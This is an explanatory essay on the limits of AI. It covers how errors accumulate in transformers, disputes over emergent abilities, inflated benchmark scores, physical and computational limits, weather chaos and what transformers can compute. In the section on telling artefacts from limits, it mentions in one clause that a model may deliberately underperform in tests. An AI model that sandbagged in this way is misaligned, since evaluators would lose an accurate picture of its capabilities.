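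Why would a model that makes 40 correct moves fail to make 255? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text. The model picks a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. For q = 2 it reduces to

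accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula, with r set to 1/10,000, with the simpler assumption that every step has the same independent chance of failure.

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% and then falls steeply as length increases, even though the model is the same at length 50 as at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, unlike the assumption of independent errors, but it failed completely on one task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models. If the explanation is right, the apparent collapse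 of reasoning is a gradual loss of precision that turns into wrong answers over a narrow range of lengths.

Engineers usually deal with this kind of unreliability by splitting up the work and checking each part. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a fresh copy of a small language model, which saw only the current position, and sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other, the vote picks the right move with probability

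1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead gives about a one in three chance of completing all the moves without a mistake, and a four-vote lead raises that to 99%. The system made no mistakes.

The failure at 8 disks was therefore a real limit for a model working alone, and a harness with error correction removed it. But the researchers, not the model, decided how to divide the task. They showed that language models can carry out a very long plan, but not whether a model could work out how to divide a less familiar problem.

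### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) suggests that the metric produces the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has probability p of getting each one right, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Its score is then p¹⁰.

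| Accuracy on each step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds 80. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 60% of steps right would score zero more often than not, and an evaluator might report that it cannot do the task. Giving credit for each correct step would have shown steady progress. Quanta Magazine describes how Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in addition problems, where larger models got more and more of the digits right. The jump is still real, though, for someone who needs the whole sum.

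The original study had already used metrics with partial credit on three of its tasks, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence. To count as emergent, the total rise in score across a series of models had to be more than 100 times the median rise from one model to the next. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the ratio is only 8.5, so a leap of 70 points would not qualify.

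*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed during training on two large sets of exam questions used as tests. Even on continuous metrics, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, performance began to improve only after the training loss (the model's error in predicting text) had fallen below a certain level.

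Chance in training can also affect whether a model shows an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition, changing only the random numbers that set their starting state and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The same ability can therefore appear to grow smoothly or arrive all at once as models get larger, depending on which runs a researcher happens to pick.

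Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sudden jumps in ability within single training runs. They used a family of small models, with ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every run at the two largest sizes did, each at a different point in training. The probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, which were at most 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous metric, so it can't have created the jump. The largest model was still tiny by current standards, and nobody can repeat the training of a leading model ten times to see whether the same holds.

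*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. A model with a flat score may therefore be improving in ways the metric doesn't show, or it may lack the ability now and acquire it abruptly later. Partial-credit scoring gives advance warning of a rise only in the first case.

### Scores that make a model look better than it is

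The inductive argument concerns errors that make models look weaker than they are, but tests can also make them look stronger. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the other 70. It scores 65%, but it can solve only 50% of questions it hasn't seen. OpenAI found memorised solutions when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Shojaee and colleagues found hints of memorisation in mathematics. The reasoning models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, while people did better on the 2025 edition. One explanation is that more of the 2024 questions were in the training data.

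Familiarity may help a model even when it has not seen the exact question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fifth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, the model's success with the tower overstated its planning skill. Its failure with 8 disks, on the other hand, may have understated its grasp of the Tower of Hanoi.

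New or secret questions prevent memorisation, but developers can still train a model on many similar tasks. A model that had practised on ten thousand games built like those in ARC-AGI-3 would do well on the hidden ones, but might do badly at a game that involves chance, which none of the ARC-AGI-3 games do. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls Astra impressive but says nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust its new ability is. Marcus expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

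The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. Its score on one benchmark had risen eightfold and it had improved at long office tasks, but it had become worse at others, including customer support for banks.

Developers also decide which results to publish. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publication. The reported hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

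Evaluators try many conditions to elicit a model's full capability, but noise tends to inflate the best score. If one model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points too high on average. An evaluator can correct this by choosing the best setup on one set of tasks and then measuring it on another.

### Limits that have lasted

People remember overturned limits more readily than limits that held up. Suppose researchers report 100 limits, and 20 turn out to be artefacts of the test or of how the model was run. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, artefacts make up 65% of the remembered cases but only 20% of the total. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible. A retest that overturns a famous result gets attention, while one that confirms it often goes unpublished. Famous limits are also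 the most surprising ones, and surprising results are more likely than ordinary ones to come from a mistake.

Several limits have persisted despite attempts to explain them away. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a program misidentify it. Researchers have since tried many designs and defences, which have made such attacks harder but have not stopped them. Hallucination has also persisted. On its own knowledge test, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for Astra's predecessor and 51% for Astra. This is a large improvement, but 51% is still far above the 4.2% that OpenAI reported on an internal test, about which it published few details.

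In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete plan, so the models only had to carry it out. They found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Using larger models did not fix this, but reasoning models were much less prone to it.

The same paper also warns against seeing a limit where there is none. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and a model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like a plateau, even though the model can now complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

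### How to tell an artefact from a limit

Evaluators can test a reported limit by changing the conditions one at a time. They should try several token budgets and check where in the run failures occur, because an early mistake is unlikely to come from a shortage of tokens. They should also use at least two harnesses, one that treats all models alike and one with the features that the developer recommends. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of harness.

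*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts, and removing worked examples from them. Removing the examples shows how much of a score came from imitating them.

Finally, another laboratory should repeat the test with new tasks and other companies' models. New tasks expose memorised answers, and a second team may notice errors the first one missed. An ordinary search program could have caught the error in Apple's River Crossing puzzles, because six pairs and a boat can be arranged in only 8,192 ways.

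A limit that survives these checks is much better supported than the inductive argument implies. If half of all reported limits are artefacts, and each of the four changes (to the budget, harness, metric and laboratory) exposes an artefact half the time, only about 6% of the limits that survive all four would be artefacts. The real figure is probably higher, because evaluators often share blind spots and a model may deliberately underperform whatever the conditions. Still, the argument's premise is that today's limits rest on the same kind of evidence as those that fell, and this is false for any limit that has passed these checks. Most disputed limits have not yet been checked this way.

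The most informative check is to look for a mechanism, because knowing it lets researchers predict which change will raise the score. Baherwani and colleagues noticed that each new ability appeared together with new attention patterns, such as looking back to the number that had followed an earlier appearance of the current number. To test whether the model had failed because it lacked these patterns, they copied them from the version saved just after an ability appeared into the version saved just before, and changed nothing else. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did, so its failure had been a real limit, caused by the missing patterns.

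## Which limits hold for any possible system?

Baherwani and colleagues found missing attention patterns that held back only some saved versions of a model. An intrinsic limit applies to every design, but the argument for it always depends on premises, and most disputes are about whether the tasks people care about satisfy those premises.

### Energy and speed

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information produces heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0, whatever it was before. The bit then no longer shows which value it had, but the laws of physics preserve the difference somewhere, in this case in the motion of nearby molecules. They gain heat of at least

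E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

The bound applies only to erasure. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that in the 1950s John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must use this much energy. The operation NOT swaps 0 and 1, so its input can be recovered from its output, and it need not produce any heat. AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so it loses information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps like NOT. In practice every computer makes errors, and getting rid of them takes energy.

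Present chips are far less efficient than Landauer's bound allows. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS, the technology in nearly all current chips, could become. It adds up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them, and make up for leaking current. The estimated ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023, though the estimate aims only for the right order of magnitude. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, chips will reach that ceiling in about two decades. The ceiling would be a method limit, because the estimate leaves out reversible designs.

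Quantum mechanics also limits computing speed. A system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a distinguishable state (ħ is the reduced Planck constant), so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass. The total number of operations per second is the same whether the energy drives one fast processor or a billion slow ones.

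| Computer | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Chips of 2023, running on one gigawatt | 2 × 10²² |
| Best possible CMOS chips, one gigawatt | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Landauer's bound, one gigawatt, 300 erased bits per operation | 10²⁷ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram, using all its energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The first three rows count arithmetic on 4-bit numbers and the last two count simpler logical operations, but the gaps between rows are so large that this difference hardly matters. Nobody expects to build the computer in the last row. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and clearing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. Its speed also depends on unsettled physics. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits about a thousand times lower for parallel work and a billion times lower for serial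 work.

These figures limit how many operations a system can perform, but a better method may solve the same problem in far fewer. The speed of light is a more immediate constraint. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If every step of a task needs the result of the step before, spreading the work over more chips can make it slower, because results have to travel between them.

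### Questions that no program can settle

No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved this result, the undecidability of the halting problem, in 1936. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. H's answer is therefore wrong when D is given its own text, so H cannot exist.

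Henry Rice later extended the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever print a certain password. For any program p that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs p and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when p stops, so a program that could always predict whether the password gets printed would solve the halting problem.

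Both theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but they allow a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or a proof about one particular program. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, seL4, does what its specification requires. They could do this because they had designed the software with the proof in mind. Rice's theorem excludes a perfect safety checker for all possible software, including AI, but it doesn't prevent people from building particular systems that can be verified.

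The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A program with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. We could therefore find out whether it stops by running it for that long, but only if its memory is small. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, and a program with 400 bits of memory can have more states than that.

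Some problems that no program can solve in general are hard even in small cases. The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can take before it stops, given its number of internal states. No program can compute the answer for every number of states. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, whether one particular machine ever stops depends on a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, an old and notoriously hard question about whole numbers.

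### Gödel's theorem and human minds

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For a system S, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in S". If S is consistent, G has no proof in S, so G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, concluded that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system S, so it can never produce S's Gödel sentence, G, but a person can see that G is true. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. If Lucas is right, AI faces a limit that people don't.

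The standard reply is that a person can see only that *if S is consistent*, then G is true, and S can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, Lucas would have to know that S is consistent. He may know this about a simple system, but his argument requires him to know it about a system that matches all his own mathematical reasoning. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People are also unreliable judges of consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to him purely logical, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

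The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects other replies. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a system equivalent to a human mind might be so complex that no human could write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, it is a truth that only others can consistently assert. Nobody concludes from this that his mind is inferior to theirs.

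Lucas answered that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep affirming both sides. But engineers can build a machine that looks for its contradictions and revises its beliefs. Roger Penrose's later version of the argument starts by assuming that some formal system F captures all his reasoning. Because he knows his reasoning is sound, he argues, he can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that F cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption. The premise that he knows himself to be sound is as doubtful as Lucas's premise. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not refute mechanism, and argues that the arithmetic Lucas would end up with is inconsistent.

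Present AI systems don't fit Lucas's description. A language model makes mistakes, so its output is not the set of theorems of a consistent system, and it can assert G as easily as a person can. Turing made the same point in 1947, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

### Problems that take too long

Some problems have a method that always works but takes impossibly long. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 routes, which for 82 cities is more than Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations. Better methods avoid trying every route, but nobody has found one that is fast on every list. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which would follow from the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP.

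This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, so some large problems can still be solved exactly. In 2006 a team that included William Cook found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An almost perfect answer is also often good enough. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the best possible one.

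Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier. Suppose a planner has a long list of conditions, such as "A attends, or B attends, or C stays away", each of which can be met in three ways. Tossing a coin to decide whether each person attends will satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share on every list, even among lists that some plan would satisfy completely.

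Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If each guess erased only one bit, a computer using a gigawatt at Landauer's bound would need about 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. A quantum computer could in principle find the key in about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which is still far too many. Nobody has proved that the usual ciphers have no shortcut, though, and an attacker can also get the message by stealing the key or tricking its owner.

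Chess shows how a limit on search can differ from a limit on ability. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking d moves ahead means examining 35^d positions. A thousandfold increase in computing therefore adds

ln 1000 / ln 35 ≈ 1.9

moves of depth, or about one move by each player. This makes more computing look almost worthless. But a program can skip any move that it has already shown to be worse than another. With ideal ordering of the moves, this reduces the effective number of choices to about √35, or six, and the same increase adds nearly four moves. If the program also drops unpromising moves and gets down to two choices per position, it adds ten.

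Good judgement about which moves to examine can reduce the search even further. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The calculation with 35 moves is correct, but it applies only to a player that examines every possible move.

### What the data do not contain

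More computing cannot supply missing information. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with identical records, and 30 of them later develop a disease. A program that sees only the records must give all 100 the same forecast, so it can be right for at most 70, by predicting "no disease" every time. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that no processing of a record can increase the information it holds about the patient.

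The limit may disappear if someone collects more data. If a gene that the hospital never tested for determines who falls ill, one blood test could raise the accuracy to 100%. But if the outcome depends on a truly random event, no test will help. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so the most anyone can predict is the probability. For most practical questions, we don't know how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

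Researchers can sometimes find a limit on what any program could predict before anyone builds one. For example, identical twins have almost the same DNA, so if the twin of someone with a disease often stays healthy, no program that reads only DNA can predict that disease reliably, however capable it is.

Some encrypted messages provably contain no information about the original text except its length. This is the case when the sender adds a random key to the message, letter by letter, and the key is as long as the message and never reused. The encrypted text is then equally compatible with every message of that length. A computer that tried every key on a five-letter message would recover "peace", "tanks" and every other five-letter word, with no way to tell which was sent. Unlike the 256-bit cipher, this method is secure against any amount of computing.

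### Chaos and the two-week horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Write δ for the error in the first measurement, Δ for the largest error a forecaster can accept and λ for the rate of growth. The forecast is useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring ten times more precisely then adds ln 10/λ, or about 6.6 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days. Each further day is harder to gain, but under this formula the horizon T grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

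Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be worse than this, because errors in small structures grow faster than errors in large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives doubling times of about five days for large weather systems and a few minutes for thunderstorms. An error in a thunderstorm soon spoils the forecast for the thunderstorm, then for the weather around it, and eventually for the whole continent. If forecasters measure ever smaller structures, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

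The times that errors take to spread from smaller to larger structures can add up to a finite total. In the scaling argument that *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* describes, each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If errors take five days to spread across the last doubling in size, they take 3.1 days to spread across the doubling before it and 2.0 days across the one before that. Continuing the series down to structures of zero size gives a total of 13.5 days.

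*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (Brisch and Kantz, 2019) fits a formula of this type to published results from an American weather model. In the fitted formula, an error E grows at the rate aE^(−β), with a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63. The table compares the two kinds of growth.

| Starting error, as a share of the largest possible | Days of forecast if errors double every two days | Days of forecast if small errors grow faster |
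|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| 1/100 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 1/10,000 | 26.6 | 15.8 |
| 0 | no limit | 15.9 |

Larger studies with weather models support the same conclusion. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) found that skilful forecasts currently reach about ten days ahead, and that a tenfold reduction in the error in the starting data would extend that by up to five days. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* found that even perfect starting data would add only four or five days, nearly all of them from the first 90% reduction in error. If these results are right, forecasts already cover about two thirds of the possible range, so this is one of the few intrinsic limits close to present performance.

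Lorenz found such a horizon in a simplified model, where the finite horizon depends on how much energy the small structures contain. Kerry Emanuel therefore overstated the result when he told Penn State that Lorenz had proved that the horizon exists "even in principle". *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes critics' objection that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for a different type of turbulence. The later estimates also come from models of the atmosphere.

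In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, a weather model trained on past weather. For 732 moments in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the later weather as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they fitted a smaller set of starting states to 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They argue that such starting states shouldn't exist if small errors destroy large-scale forecasts within two weeks.

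But the adjustments used the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have. Suppose someone writes down 20 coin tosses and then searches a hundred million settings of a random number generator. She will almost certainly find one that reproduces all 20, but it won't help her predict the next toss. The weather experiment is less extreme, because Vonich and Hakim had far fewer numbers to adjust than to match. Their corrections also formed sensible patterns, such as a stronger circulation in the tropics, where other evidence suggests that the circulation in the original data was too weak.

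Forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather lost their advantage at about 30 days. This is roughly what we would expect if the fit kept the forecast close to the real weather until day 14 and the forecast then decayed like an ordinary one, so the result may not mean that forecasts can reach twice the usual limit.

Part of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. At four days, the adjusted starting states reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. So a good fit after the event doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. Two weeks is still the best estimate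 of the horizon for forecasts made in advance, but it rests on models and could change.

People can still get some of what they want from forecasts even where forecasting is limited. Nobody can predict the rain on a given day next year, but engineers can estimate how often a river will flood and build a higher bank.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, some of them with William Macready. One of the theorems implies that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

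Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, and a learner knows which of the first six are poisonous. The other two could both be safe, both be poisonous, or be one of each in either order, which makes four possibilities. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both right in one possibility, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Across the four, it averages one right out of two, the same as guessing. A learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it has seen does equally well.

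François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that general intelligence does not exist. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those in which the first six mushrooms have nothing to do with the other two. Almost all possible worlds are pure noise. If we write each world's complete list of answers as a string of bits, fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be compressed by more than ten bits. In our world, related mushrooms tend to contain the same poisons, unsupported objects fall, and a few equations describe a vast range of events. A learner that expects such regularities will do better here than one that doesn't.

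The theorem proves that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. An AI system could therefore do badly in an environment that breaks the assumptions it learned from its training data. The theorem doesn't limit how well a system can do in the world as it is.

### Tasks with a top score

Some tasks have a best possible result. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no future system can beat a program that plays perfectly. Every position of a standard Rubik's cube has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, and some positions need all 20. A program that sorts ten items by comparing two at a time needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about two million.

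Even a solved game can leave some room for improvement. Perfect play guarantees a draw in draughts, but a player who sets good traps may win more often against people who make mistakes.

Even when a task has a maximum score, there are always harder tasks. Someone can always ask for the factors of a longer number, and Gödel's theorem means that no fixed set of consistent axioms can prove or disprove every statement in arithmetic. A top score on one task therefore doesn't limit what a system can do on others. But the existence of harder tasks doesn't show that any system could keep solving them, or that the solutions would be worth having.

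### Where people stand

All these limits apply to people too. Brains use energy and give off heat, nobody can predict a fair coin, and mathematicians have no general method for telling which programs stop. Lucas's argument fails to show that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people.

On most tasks, people perform far below the limits that hold for any possible system. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible conventional chips could perform nearly a hundred times as many 4-bit operations on the same 20 watts. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and got it badly wrong. Computers, which face the same limits from chaos, now make useful forecasts ten days ahead.

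On some tasks people already reach the limit, so an AI system can at best equal them. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and cells in the human eye can respond to a single particle of light. But none of these arguments gives a reason to expect AI to stop at the human level in general. If progress does stop there, the cause will be something else, such as the design of transformers (the networks behind today's language models) or the data that developers train them on.

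## What does theory say about where current methods will stop?

A proof that AI built in a certain way can never do a particular task would establish a method limit without any testing. Researchers have looked for such proofs since the early days of neural networks. The most famous one was correct, but people drew the wrong conclusions from it for years.

### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify pictures. At a demonstration in 1958, it had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. The *New York Times* reported that year that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

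Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such a machine could compute at all. Their perceptron has a set of detectors φ, each of which examines part of a picture X and outputs 1 or 0. The machine answers "yes" if

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

where α_φ is the weight of each detector and θ is a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. If one detector could examine the whole picture, it could do all the work by itself, so Minsky and Papert studied detectors that each cover a small area or a few points.

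Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small area can determine whether a figure is all in one piece. One example is a figure with three long parallel lines, in which a short stroke at each end joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes reach the same outer line, the other outer line is separate. If they reach different outer lines, the figure is in one piece.

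Suppose both strokes are at the top and the weighted sum is 3 below the threshold, so the machine correctly answers "no". Moving the left stroke to the bottom connects the figure, so that change must add more than 3 for the machine to answer "yes". The same is true of moving only the right stroke. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so the effects of the two changes add together. Moving both strokes therefore adds more than 6, and the machine answers "yes" to a figure in two pieces. Every choice of weights produces a mistake like this, so further training cannot help.

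A network with an extra layer can avoid some limits of this kind. Suppose a network should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With a single layer, each input's weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together also exceed it. If each weight is 1, an extra unit that switches on only when both inputs are on can subtract 2 from the sum, bringing it back to zero. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train the middle units.

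The book offered only an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be sterile, and described confirming or rejecting this as an important problem. Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that it had shown much less than that and had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the field. By then David Rumelhart and colleagues had popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. One of their networks learned the two-input task in 2,232 rounds of training.

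The theorem about connected figures is still true, but readers wrongly applied it to networks it didn't cover. Papert recalled that even after he and Minsky had worked with perceptrons for years, they sometimes needed years more to prove or refute a single intuition about them.

### What a transformer can compute

A large transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred, to produce each token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input doesn't add sequential steps. Researchers have proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate takes a simple vote of its inputs, much as a perceptron does, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

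Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and gives a model a list of swaps. A person can easily follow the ball one swap at a time. But if a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can immediately name the right cup for lists of every length. The same limit applies to deciding whether a route exists between two places in a city of one-way streets, a problem related to Minsky and Papert's.

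*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how writing intermediate tokens before answering changes what a transformer can compute. The model runs all its layers again for each new token, and that token can record the result of the previous step. In the cup problem, the model can write down where the ball is after every swap.

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
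|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory, so still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as following the ball |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

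The main idea of the proof is that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The limit on immediate answers therefore applies only when the network answers without writing intermediate tokens, and reasoning models already write them.

The limit on immediate answers may also apply only to inputs far longer than any that people use. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. If each round needs three layers, a network with 90 layers can complete 30 rounds, enough for about a billion swaps. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which GPT-4 failed at such problems on inputs of ordinary length. If the estimate of three layers is even roughly right, the theorem does little to explain these failures, which came from what GPT-4 had learned in training.

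The positive results in the table have a similar gap, because they prove that suitable weights exist in a slightly idealised transformer but not that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims to prove that training can succeed, but such proofs cover only simplified tasks and networks. The number of steps may also be impractical. For an input of 100,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing ten billion tokens.

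### Tools and external memory

A model that can run code can write a ten-line program to follow the ball, and the program will be as reliable on a million swaps as on ten. Another restriction is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so without external memory it has a finite number of possible states. If it can save notes to files and read them back, its memory can grow with the task.

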